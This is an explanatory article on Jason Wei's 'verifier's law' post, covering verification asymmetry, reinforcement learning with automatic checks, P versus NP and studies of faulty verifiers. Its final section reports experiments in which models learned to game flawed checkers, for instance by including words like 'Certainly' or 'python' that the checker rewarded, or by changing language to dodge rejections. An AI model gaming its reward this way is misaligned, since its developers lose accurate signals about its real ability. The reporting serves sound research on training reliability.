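# Jason Wei's "Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law": its claims, its examples and how they have held up

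## The post, its background and its reception

Verifier's law is a claim about which tasks artificial intelligence (AI) will learn to do. It comes from Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, a blog post of about a thousand words published in July 2025. Wei, an AI researcher, observes that some tasks take far more effort to solve than to check. A sudoku, for example, can take an hour to fill in but only a minute to check. He calls this gap asymmetry of verification, and adds that people can widen it by first preparing an answer key or a set of tests, for instance. His law is that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to the task's verifiability, and that AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. Five properties make a task verifiable in Wei's sense: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks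 can run at once, the result of the check closely tracks real quality, and solutions are easy to rank. His main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models propose programs, an automatic score ranks them, and the best ones become the starting point for new proposals. Wei expected AI to solve any solvable problem with all five properties within "the next few years", and he forecast a "jagged edge of intelligence", with AI much stronger at tasks that are easy to check.

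### Wei in July 2025

When the post appeared, Wei worked at OpenAI. He was already known as first author of the 2022 paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which he wrote while at Google Brain. The Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心 describes the method in a profile of him, *思维链之父Jason Wei离开Meta，加盟200亿美元AI独角兽* (2026). The user adds a few worked examples to the prompt, with the intermediate steps written out, and leaves the model itself unchanged. A large enough model then works through its own steps and does much better on problems that need several steps.

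Wei joined OpenAI in 2023 and worked on both training models and evaluating their answers, the two sides of the post's subject. He worked on o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and on Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes up what it finds. He also helped build benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. 机器之心 lists three: SimpleQA, with 4,326 factual questions that each have a definite answer; BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find on the web but quick to check; and HealthBench, for which doctors wrote detailed criteria for scoring medical conversations.

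Wei's other writing from the period raises similar concerns. In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, a companion post, he calls himself an "RL diehard" and recalls spending a month of 2025 revisiting design decisions in Deep Research that he had first made on instinct, testing the effect of each. An older essay on his blog, about what makes a benchmark succeed, asks for grading that is "extremely correct" and attributes the limited uptake of BIG-Bench, a large benchmark, to the labour of running it. The verifier's law post makes the same demands in two of its five properties, low noise and speed.

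Wei announced the essay on X on 16 July 2025, according to OKX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose website republishes posts from X. An update of the same date in The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025) reported that Wei and a colleague, Hyung Won Chung, were leaving OpenAI for Meta (the title should say "superintelligence team"). The
 update drew on a Wired story that relied on unnamed sources. Bruce Gil, in *Zuckerberg Isn’t Done Stealing OpenAI’s Crown Jewels*, noted that neither man had publicly confirmed the move, and quoted the "life lessons" text, which Wei had also posted on X, as a cryptic message. Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta* reported that at least ten OpenAI researchers had moved to Meta by then. A copy of Wei's X profile that OKX kept from about a week later still listed him at OpenAI. The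 post is best read as the personal view of an OpenAI researcher who was about to leave.

Wei stayed at Meta for a little over a year. In November 2026 he became chief scientist of Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to design realistic tasks for AI models and judge the results. According to 机器之心, Wei said he chose Mercor because data would shape the next frontier of AI as more companies began to train models.

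### Rewards, verifiers and why they mattered

Wei's law concerns training. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities that depend on its parameters, the numbers set during training. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts a task, the attempt receives a score called the reward, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

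Suppose the model writes eight solutions to a competition problem whose answer is 42. The two that end in 42 receive a reward of 1 and the other six receive 0, so the average reward is 0.25. In one common form of the method, the program compares each solution's reward with that average, which puts the correct solutions 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. It then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the correct solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. Over many thousands of problems, habits that tend to lead to right answers, such as rechecking a step, become more frequent even if no one wrote examples of them for the model to copy.

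The share of attempts that pass, here two in eight, is the pass rate. It must be above zero for this method to work, because if all eight solutions fail, every reward equals the average and training does not favour any attempt over another. Developers therefore usually start with imitation, training the model on good examples until it sometimes succeeds. After that, Wei explains, the model does better by learning from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of the people it would otherwise copy. He gives the example of school-style maths problems, where specialists accept that RL beats training on solutions written by humans.

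A verifier is whatever does the checking, which can be a program, an answer key, a person or another model. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a function V that takes a problem x and a response r and returns a judgment. In the simplest case, V(x, r) is 1 for "accept" and 0 for "reject". Yegon Kim's *Rethinking verifiability* separates coding tasks that come with their own tests from competition problems that can be checked only against the true answers, which the model does not see. This difference matters because an answer key exists only for problems somebody has already solved, while a good test can also score solutions to unsolved ones.

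RL with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is RL in which an automatic check of this sort supplies the reward. Earlier chatbots had mostly learned from a second model that predicted which answers people would prefer. These predictions are approximate, and a model under long training can learn to exploit their mistakes. Comparing a final answer with a key takes little computation and leaves less room for such exploitation. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, and described how automatic checks on maths and code had driven much of its training, so other developers could try the method. This is the background to Wei's remark that RL "finally works in a general sense". He then treats the ability to verify solutions as equivalent to the ability to build an RL environment, meaning a task together with a way of scoring attempts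 at it. If that is right, people can use this method to train a model on any task they can check automatically.

Kevin Lu, a researcher Wei admired, did not share the general enthusiasm for RL. Days before the post, Lu wrote that reasoning models were great in narrow domains but a smaller leap than GPT-4 had been, and he feared that the field would again do RL research "that doesn't matter". He thought RL lacked a source of tasks as rich as the internet had been for text. Wei shared the piece and, according to OKX's copy of his feed, commented that he had read it immediately.

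### The essay that Wei recommends

Wei's post ends by pointing readers to a blog post by Alperen Keles, "Verifiability is the Limit", from March 2025. Keles writes about software and argues more cautiously than Wei. Every program has to match what its maker intended. Programmers used to divide their time between writing, reading and verifying code. They can now have a language model write it, but they still have to verify it themselves, because only the person who wants the program knows what it is for. If a second model writes tests for the first model's code, someone still has to check whether the tests express the right intention.

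Keles uses this to explain why language models seemed so much better at the visible part of a website than at the server behind it. He suggests that a person can verify an interface by looking at it and tell the model at once what is wrong, whereas checking a server means preparing inputs, sending them and comparing the outputs with the expected ones. He doubts a popular alternative explanation, that models had seen more interface code, because server code is about as common and more uniform. He presents his own explanation as a hypothesis and admits that the evidence is anecdotal.

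The two authors come close to each other on one point. Keles tentatively expected language models to succeed in every domain with a "perfect oracle", a source of feedback that always gives a correct verdict, as the judge in a programming contest does. That is not far from the second sentence of Wei's law. But Keles thought almost no useful software has such an oracle, and where Wei looks forward to a world in which AI solves anything people can measure, Keles asks for better ways of measuring. One of his suggestions is property-based testing: the programmer states a rule that must hold for all inputs, and the computer tries random inputs in search of a violation. One general rule is easier for a person to inspect than a long list of separate tests. (Keles later put forward a counterexample to Wei's prediction.)

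### "Law" and "rule"

Wei's text circulates in more than one version. An early one, *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, survives in an English–Chinese edition that Harry Wong made in July 2025. The claim is called a "law" both there and in Wei's announcement on X. The early version has neither the recommendation of Keles nor a section on P = NP, the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. A December 2025 copy of the blog's index page, which prints the posts in full, uses "verifier's rule" throughout and includes a section distinguishing the rule from P = NP. A May 2026 copy of the post's own page uses "law" again and lacks that section, but includes the line about Keles.

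Wei most likely published the "law" text first, added the recommendation of Keles at some point, and by December had changed "law" to "rule" and written the extra section. The May 2026 copy would then preserve an older version of the text. Wong gives a shorter web address for the original than the one readers used on the discussion site Hacker News, so the post may have existed on two pages, only one of which Wei revised. He may also have revised the text and later changed his mind. The copies do not show which happened, and they contain no explanation of the new word. "Rule" is more modest than "law", but the change is little evidence of a retreat, because the two sentences of the claim are otherwise identical in both versions.

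Readers had asked about P versus NP before December. It was the subject of the opening comment on Hacker News, and other commenters there discussed it. No source shows that these comments led Wei to add the section, and the question is so obviously related to his subject that he may have added it unprompted.

### How far the post travelled

That Hacker News thread was small. The copy on frontpage, a site that mirrors Hacker News, shows 17 points and eight comments. One commenter agreed with Wei and claimed to have been saying the same "for years", which suggests the idea was already circulating. The audience on X was much larger. OKX's copy of the announcement shows an unlabelled figure of 298.81K, most likely a view count. This was ordinary for Wei, whose post about self-improving AI has 339.89K on the same page.

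Interest in the post lasted beyond the first week. Wong's translation was an early sign of interest among Chinese readers. A year later the blogger NOTA6 (2026) explained the post to Chinese readers in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, crediting it with organizing a vague thought the blogger already had. By then the introduction of Wei as an OpenAI researcher was out of date. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a similar case for verifiability in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced.

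Researchers have also adopted the post's vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues cite "Wei, 2025" for the term "verification asymmetry" and add examples of their own, such as factoring large numbers, where multiplying the proposed factors confirms an answer that was hard to find. They studied a harder case than Wei's puzzles, in which the verifier is a language model without an answer key. Fifteen models served as both solvers and checkers on problems from 12 benchmarks. The checkers recognised correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, and they caught weak solvers' errors more often than strong solvers' errors. A task's verifiability is therefore less fixed than the wording of the law might suggest, because for this kind of verifier the difficulty of checking depends partly on which model produced the solution and can grow as solvers improve.

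Wei, by then a Meta researcher, returned to the law in a talk to the Stanford AI Club. Sungsoo Kim (2025) reposted the club's description of the talk in *Key Ideas in AI in 2025* on 28 October 2025. The talk prompted at least one investor, Founder Collective, to write about it. Its *Asymmetry of Verification* treats the law as the explanation for AI's uneven abilities, such as why it does well at competition maths but poorly at translating Tlingit, a Native American language with few speakers.

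An unsigned summary of Wei's talk, *Jason Wei — 3 Key Ideas in AI in 2025*, lists the law as the second of three ideas, after the falling cost of machine intelligence and before the jagged edge. Under the last heading, Wei gave further predictors of fast progress. AI improves faster at digital tasks than at physical ones, tasks that are easy for people tend to be easier for AI, and plentiful data helps. AI could therefore improve slowly at a task that is simple to check, for example because each attempt needs a robot. Wei allowed an exception for scarce data where a single clear measure of success exists, because a system can then generate its own training material by making attempts and scoring them, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned board games by playing against itself.

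## Asymmetry of verification and its examples

One way to measure asymmetry of verification is the ratio S/V, where S is the effort of producing a solution and V is the effort of checking a proposed one. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve and a minute to check has a ratio of 60. Wei doesn't give this formula, but he sorts his examples into tasks that are easier to check than to solve, tasks that take about as long to check as to solve, and tasks that are harder to check. The ratio depends on who is checking and what they have at hand, so some of his examples can move from one group to another.

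### Tasks that are easier to check

Sudoku is the clearest example. A finished grid is correct if each of its 9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, and the digits printed in the puzzle are still in place. Checking the 27 groups of nine cells takes 243 readings and no insight. A puzzle with 30 printed digits leaves 51 empty cells and about 5 × 10^48 ways to fill them. Solvers don't try them all, because each printed digit rules out many others, but they still have to follow long chains of deduction and sometimes back out of a wrong guess. Crosswords, which Wei mentions alongside sudoku, fit a little less well. Crossing letters confirm that the words fit together, but whether a word answers its clue can be a matter of judgement.

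BrowseComp questions have a similar structure. Suppose the task is to find a 1930s novel by a practising doctor that is set on an island and was later filmed by two directors. Finding it could mean opening hundreds of web pages, but anyone who already has a title can check the four conditions in a few minutes. That check doesn't establish that no other novel fits, so the person who wrote the question has to rule out alternatives or accept some risk of rejecting a correct answer.

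The website example is weaker. Wei says that a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years to write, but that any layperson can quickly check whether it works properly. A layperson can see whether pages load and uploaded photos appear, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, whether a disk failure would destroy people's photos, or what would happen if a million users arrived at once. They can easily show that the site is broken, since one failed upload is enough. Similarly, a security expert who finds a hole can prove it by breaking in, but to show that there are no holes, they would have to consider everything an attacker might try.

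### Tasks where checking takes as long or longer

Wei is right that checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as computing it, but this near-symmetry doesn't extend to arithmetic in general. The obvious way to check a sum is to add the numbers again. No reliable check can be much faster, because any digit could be wrong and reading them all is already most of the work of adding. Multiplying two 900-digit numbers by the school method takes 810,000 single-digit products, but a checker can divide each number by 9, multiply the two remainders, and test whether the result leaves the same remainder as the proposed answer when divided by 9. This takes a few thousand small steps and misses roughly one random error in nine. Repeating the check with other divisors catches most of the rest.

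His other example in this group is a data-processing program, where understanding someone else's code can take as long as writing your own. Checking the output often helps little. For example, if a script merges a million customer records, nobody has a correct merged list to compare the result with, so the checker has to read the code.

Wei's examples of tasks that are harder to check than to do are writing an essay and proposing a diet. A writer can put ten statistics into an essay in ten minutes, and a fact-checker then has to trace each one to its source. Wei cites Brandolini's law, an internet adage that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", takes seconds to propose and years of trials to evaluate.

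### Producing a candidate and producing a correct solution

The most substantial objection on Hacker News concerns this last group. In frontpage's copy of the thread, a commenter called weinzierl argues that Wei changes what he measures between examples. For sudoku, Wei counts the effort of finding a correct solution, but for the essay he counts the effort of writing any essay, even one full of errors. Filling a sudoku grid with any 81 digits is also quick, and producing an essay without errors is slow.

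The objection is correct as a reading of the post. Producing a candidate, producing a correct solution and knowing that the solution is correct are separate, and they can take very different amounts of time and effort. Someone might name a healthy diet by luck in five seconds and still need years to find out that it was healthy.

weinzierl also makes a stronger claim, that proving a solution correct can never take more effort than constructing it. Another commenter, jkaptur, mentions the halting problem, which supplies a standard test of claims like this. The task is to write a computer program that eventually stops. Anyone can do it: a program that prints one word and ends will do. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether it stops. Producing a correct example is trivial here, and checking whatever example arrives is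 impossible in general.

One reply is that the easy programs are also easy to check. A person who asks for a program that stops and receives one whose behaviour is unclear can ask for a plainer one. This is good advice for many kinds of delegated work. It is less reassuring when the program's author wants to deceive, because a program can look as if it obviously stops and contain a trick that keeps it running. Since the author needs only one trick that works, the checker has to be ready for anything the author might submit.

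Another reply is that a checker can always solve the problem afresh and compare the answers, so checking takes no more work than solving the problem once and making the comparison. This works for the 900-digit sum, which has a single right answer, but not for essays, because writing an accurate essay yourself doesn't tell you whether someone else's is accurate.

The claim by weinzierl is close to right when the producer knows why the solution is correct and passes that knowledge on. If the producer was lucky or withholds the reasons, checking can take much more work than producing the solution did. For example, someone who chooses two large prime numbers and multiplies them knows that the product has exactly two prime factors. Someone who receives only the product generally has to factor it to find this out, which is far more work, but checking is easy if they also receive the two primes.

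The relevant measure for Wei's purposes is the effort it takes to judge an arbitrary candidate, because in RL the verifier has to score each attempt as it stands. It can't replace a doubtful essay with a better one. The essay and the diet are therefore fair examples of tasks that are hard to train on, even though the comparison Wei uses to introduce them is inconsistent with his sudoku example.

### Work done beforehand

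Preparing an answer key or a set of tests, which Wei calls front-loading, costs effort only once. Suppose a mathematician spends an hour working out the answer to a competition problem and a model then makes 1,000 attempts at it. The preparation comes to 3.6 seconds per attempt, and each comparison with the key takes almost no time. Test cases do the same for code. LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, runs each submission against prepared inputs, so that nobody has to read it. (This depends on the tests covering enough cases, and some suites do not.)

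Sometimes preparation speeds up only some of the checking. For the request "Name a Dutch soccer player", Wei suggests preparing a list of famous ones. A checker can immediately accept any name on the list, but has to investigate any other name before rejecting it, because it could belong to a little-known Dutch player.

Kim argues that checking a final answer in competition maths without the answer key is almost as hard as solving the problem, because the number alone doesn't show how the solver reached it. A written derivation helps, since the checker can follow its steps. To check a completed Sudoku, a person needs only the rules, even if nobody has solved the puzzle before.

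For open problems in mathematics, the most important check of this kind is formal proof. A mathematician or a model can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check that every step follows from the earlier ones. When OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, it included a Lean version that anyone can check by machine, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Writing and verifying that version took a further 17 hours with GPT-6 Astra, one of the company's models. Checking a formal proof takes little effort, but a mathematician or a model has to write it first, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the original question.

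### P versus NP

In computer science, the question of whether P equals NP is an older and more exact way of asking how solving relates to checking. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size, such as n² or n³. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does this sudoku have a solution?", asked of grids of any size, is in NP because a filled-in grid is such evidence. No one knows of equally short evidence that a large sudoku has no solution.

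The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 possible choices, but checking one takes a single pass through the list. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, which would mean that 3-SAT has no fast (polynomial-time) algorithm. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) gives two of the reasons: many people have looked for a fast algorithm for problems like this and failed, and a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give one for every problem in NP. The post describes the second reason as more convincing and neither as a proof.

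The question was still open in early December 2026, but in October OpenAI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that every algorithm for 3-SAT with n variables needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. Lance Fortnow explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Ignoring smaller factors, the new algorithm takes 2^(kn(log log n)/√(log n)) steps, for some constant k. Because (log log n)/√(log n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn for any c above zero. The algorithm is still far from polynomial time, and it doesn't give a faster way to solve some other well-known problems in NP, such as the travelling salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT creates too many variables.

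The algorithm also does not make any real puzzle easier. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which covers anything that could fit in a computer's memory. He also checked that the Lean statement matches what OpenAI intended, though for a slightly weaker bound.

In late November OpenAI and Anthropic each proved that VP ≠ VNP, the counterpart of P ≠ NP for computing polynomials by addition and multiplication. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two papers appeared about four hours apart, and quotes an Oxford researcher who thinks the P versus NP question still needs new methods.

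In his later section on P = NP, Wei writes that his claim does not concern how long AI would take to solve a problem. He adds that it covers tasks outside computing, such as finding the best catalyst for a chemical reaction or the car shape with the fastest quarter-mile time, if people build systems that measure the results quickly and at scale. He is right that the questions differ, because P versus NP concerns the worst case as inputs grow without limit, while Wei is interested in particular tasks that people want done. For example, a proof that P ≠ NP would not stop AI from solving every newspaper sudoku.

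Wei's supporting example is less like NP. He says that competition maths takes far more computation to solve than to verify "given that we already have the answer key". In NP, the checker has only the problem and the proposed evidence. An answer key makes any question with one definite answer trivial to check, however hard it was to solve, so the example shows the effect of preparing a key rather than a property of the problem itself.

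Leaving out time also makes the law harder to test. Given unlimited time, a computer could solve any sudoku by trying every grid. A commenter in the Hacker News thread mentions a class of problems called TFNP, which is close to what Wei describes as "possible to solve and easy to verify". These problems always have a solution, and checking one is fast. For example, any ten different two-digit numbers form 1,023 non-empty groups, but no group can add up to more than 945, so two groups must have the same sum. This proves that the two groups exist but doesn't show how to find them. A computer finds them at once for ten numbers, but for long lists of very large numbers the search can be enormous. Unless Wei's law includes a time limit, "will be solved" means little in such cases.

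### Which tasks models check better than they solve

Wei bases his groups on everyday experience of people checking answers. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, measured something similar for language models. They tested 37 openly available models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on nine sets of problems. One model answered, and a model then judged the answer "correct" or "incorrect" without seeing an answer key. The judge was either the same model, another from the same family, or one from a different family.

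Their main measure is verifier gain, which assumes that a model keeps answering a question until the verifier accepts an answer. It is the share of accepted answers that are right, minus the share of all answers that are right. If a model gets 50 of 100 answers right, and the verifier accepts 45 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones, then 45 of the 60 accepted answers are right. Accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, a gain of 25 percentage points. Verifier gain is more informative than the verifier's own accuracy, because a useless verifier that rejects everything is still 90% accurate on a task where models are right only one time in ten.

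Gains were higher for sudoku, 3-SAT and the maths problem sets GSM8K (school level) and AIME (competition level). They were lower for general knowledge, common sense and specialist science, where judging an answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it. This pattern matches Wei's intuition and extends it to factual questions, which can be quick to check with a reference book but not from memory. The AIME result is less certain, because some of the models' training data may have included similar problems.

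Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from having a model in another family judge them. A model was also more likely to accept another's mistakes when their solutions were more alike. Lu and colleagues suspect that some reasoning models also had little left to gain because they already check themselves as they work. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from the Qwen3 family and in 1–2% of those from Llama 3.

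The puzzles were too small to show much of the asymmetry that Wei has in mind. Each sudoku had only 12 empty cells, so a person might fill them in faster than they could inspect all 27 groups. The 3-SAT problems had at most eight variables, so there were at most 256 combinations to try. The higher gains on these tasks probably come from the rules, which give the verifier definite steps to follow, since puzzles this small don't require the enormous searches that make large versions hard.

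The ninth task was multiplying two 4×4 matrices, or grids of numbers. There is a shortcut for checking such a product, although Lu and colleagues say there is none like the one for sudoku. To test whether A × B = C, the checker picks a random column of numbers r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. This saves little for 4×4 matrices, but for 1,000×1,000 matrices it takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion by the school method. Repeating the check a few times makes it very unlikely that a wrong answer passes. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that multiplying n×n matrices using only additions and multiplications takes at least about n^2.25 steps (discussed in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult*, 2026). The random check needs only about n², so for large matrices checking provably takes fewer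 steps than solving.

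## Verifier's law and its five properties

Wei's law consists of two claims. The first, about the effort of training, is that "the ease of training AI to solve a task is proportional to how ..." The second is a prediction that "all tasks that are possible to solve and easy to verify will be solved ..." This prediction could come true even if the first claim were false, for example if AI learned these tasks mainly by imitation. Researchers can already test the first claim by making a check better or worse and seeing what happens to training.

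The law is more reasonable if "proportional" is read loosely, to mean that if two tasks are otherwise alike, AI is easier to train on the one that is easier to verify. Taken literally, it means that doubling a task's verifiability doubles the ease of training, which nobody could measure because Wei gives no unit for either quantity. The literal reading also implies that AI can't learn a task with no verifiability, although models learn a great deal by imitating text that nobody has checked.

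The law is about verifiability, not the asymmetry in the post's title. Adding two 900-digit numbers has almost no asymmetry, but a program can grade the answer in a fraction of a second. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, 2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and its accuracy rose to 85.6%. The untrained model scored 20.6%, or 53.3% when its output was sampled less randomly. A task that takes a century to solve and a year to check has a ratio S/V of 100, but a model that received each reward a year late would learn almost nothing.

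Asymmetry matters because when solving a task is much harder than checking it, a trained model can produce solutions that the checker could not. By contrast, a program that grades sums by adding the numbers has already solved the task, so nobody needs a language model for it.

### The five properties

Wei calls the five properties objective truth (people agree on which solutions are good), fast (a check takes seconds), scalable (many checks can run at once), low noise (the result of a check closely matches the solution's quality) and continuous reward (solutions to a single problem can easily be ranked, not just marked right or wrong). The table applies them to four of his examples.

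| Property | Sudoku | Website like Instagram | Facts in an essay | Diet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Yes | Partly: people agree about crashes, less about design | Mostly | Partly: people weigh health and pleasure differently |
| Fast | Yes | Yes for single features, no for security | No | No: it takes years |
| Scalable | Yes | Yes, with automated tests | Partly: it takes many fact-checkers | Partly: it takes many volunteers |
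| Low noise | Yes | No: tests miss faults | Partly: sources can be wrong | No: people stray from diets |
| Continuous reward | Partly: count the correct rows, columns and boxes | Yes: share of tests passed | Yes: share of claims that are true | Yes: average change in health |

Sudoku does worst on continuous reward, because a grid can satisfy every row and column rule and still need most of its cells changed. The diet example does better on that property, yet sudoku is far easier to train on, so the five properties don't count equally. Wei gives no weights for combining them.

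One property also cannot always make up for another. If a check takes an hour but 3,600 checks run at once, results arrive at an average of one per second, but the training program still has to wait an hour before each update of the model. Egashira and colleagues made 500 updates in their main runs. The checking alone would take about three weeks at an hour per update, compared with about eight minutes at a second per update.

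### Karpathy's three conditions

In *Verifiability*, the post that Willison quoted, Karpathy asks how far an AI can "practice" a task. He says the environment must be resettable, so that the model can start again; efficient, so that it can make many attempts; and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. Karpathy doesn't mention Wei and connects the idea to an older essay of his own, so he may well have reached it independently.

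Karpathy's "efficient" largely overlaps with Wei's speed and scalability, but Wei has no counterpart to "resettable". A model can restart a sudoku any number of times, but a company can't restart a merger negotiation it has ruined. Wei's list is stricter about the reward. Karpathy counts the time people spend watching videos as verifiable, and a video platform can measure it exactly. But people disagree about whether more watching is better, so the task lacks objective truth unless the goal is simply to increase watch time.

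Karpathy also expects AI to improve at tasks that are not verifiable, through imitation or because skills it learned elsewhere happen to carry over. This is another reason not to read "proportional" literally.

### Many steps with much signal

Wei explains the law by arguing that neural networks learn most when a task has these properties, because training can then take many gradient steps (small adjustments to the model's parameters) with a lot of signal in each. Fast, scalable checks allow more steps, and the quality of the reward affects how much the model can learn from each.

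If rewards are 1 or 0 and the pass rate is p, the average reward is also p. The variance, which measures how much rewards differ from that average, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). It reaches its maximum of 0.25 at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it is about 0.01, because nearly every attempt earns the same reward.

The effect is stronger for methods that compare attempts within a group. With eight attempts at p = 0.01, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99⁸, or about 92%, and the model then learns nothing from the group because the rewards are identical. At p = 0.5, the chance that all eight fail or all eight pass is under 1%. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, note that groups with identical rewards are common even when the verifier is correct. Such groups also occur when a task has become too easy. At p = 0.99,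 all eight attempts pass about 92% of the time.

A rare success is weighted heavily. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual formula, which also divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation (the square root of the variance). If one attempt in a group of eight passes, it scores about +2.65 and each failure scores about −0.38. If four pass, each pass scores +1 and each failure scores −1. But at p = 0.01, the model needs about 104 attempts, on average, to produce one group in which the rewards differ.

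The law's first sentence ties ease of training to verifiability, but ease of training also depends on how often the model passes. An answer key grades easy and hard competition problems equally well, but a model that passes half the time will learn quickly and one that never passes won't learn at all. Checks that take little compute help somewhat, because they make it practical to sample more attempts per problem. If each attempt has a 1% chance of passing, the chance that all fail drops from 92% with eight attempts to 53% with 64. A continuous reward can help more. If the reward is the share of tests passed, a wrong program that passes two tests out of three scores higher than one that passes none.

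Wei concedes that most benchmarks lack a continuous reward, but says that averaging pass/fail results over many examples can supply one. A model that solves 63 of 100 sudokus scores 0.63, which researchers can compare with another model's 0.58. But Wei's fifth property requires ranking solutions to a single problem, which the average doesn't do. Every failed attempt at a sudoku gets the same reward, even if some are closer to correct than others.

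Wei's remark does hold when the solution is itself something that runs on many examples, such as a program that solves sudokus. Counting how many of 100 puzzles each program solves is a good way to rank them. Researchers who improve a model against a benchmark are in a similar position, and Wei may have had this case in mind.

### Errors in real checkers

Checks can be noisy even in competition maths, the standard example of a verifiable task. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited four programs that compare a model's answer with the correct one. Xin rewrote 4,990 correct answers in ways that could not change their mathematical meaning, such as adding a full stop or turning a fraction into a decimal. A checker that rejects such a rewrite must be wrong, so nobody has to judge the individual cases.

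The four checkers gave 307,420 verdicts, some of them on deliberately wrong answers. Depending on the checker, they accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the answers that were equivalent to the correct one and that they should have been able to handle. Two configurations of the same software accepted 53.8% and 79.9%. In its default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Another checker accepted some wrong answers when the numbers were large, because it allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the answer was 10,000.

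Xin didn't train any models, and real models don't add stray full stops as often as the rewrites do. The acceptance rates therefore don't show how many of a model's correct answers a checker would reject in training. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that comes closer to measuring this. It found that 38.5% of 226,000 responses a checker had rejected were correct.

Software tests have similar problems. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real programming tasks, in which a model has to fix a reported problem with code that passes hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers examined 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required particular details of the code that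 a correct solution didn't need. For example, one set of tests required a function called "get_annotation", a name that wasn't in the task description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, so 59.4% is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. Still, the 82 flawed tasks mean that at least about 16% of the 500 are flawed, although three experts had reviewed each task before the benchmark's release. Preparing tests in advance, as Wei recommends, makes checking fast, but making the checks accurate takes much more work.

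### Training with a faulty verifier

Random noise does less damage than these figures suggest. Suppose a verifier accepts a share *a* of wrong solutions and rejects a share *b* of correct ones, at random. A correct solution then gets an average reward of 1 − *b* and a wrong one gets *a*, a difference of *J* = 1 − *a* − *b*. With *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, *J* is 0.5, so the signal is weaker but still favours correct solutions. According to the analysis in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), random errors mainly slow learning when *J* is above zero, but training makes the model worse when *J* is below zero. Experiments on programming tasks showed the same boundary.

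Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also trained models to program. When they reversed all the verdicts in a random 20% of groups, the average test score of an 8-billion-parameter model stayed within one percentage point of the 89.0% it reached with correct verdicts. Their 95% interval runs from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better, so the true loss could be larger.

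Errors with a pattern can be much worse. Egashira and colleagues started with an exact checker for their sums and added one kind of error at a time. They then used the exact checker to test the trained models on 500 new sums.

| Error added to the checker | Accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy of OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
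| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models avoided the wrongful rejections by changing the format of their answers. In a more extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, and Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. Wrongful acceptances left the models less to learn from. Under the 10% tolerance, almost every attempt earned a reward after about 50 updates, so rewards differed little within each group.

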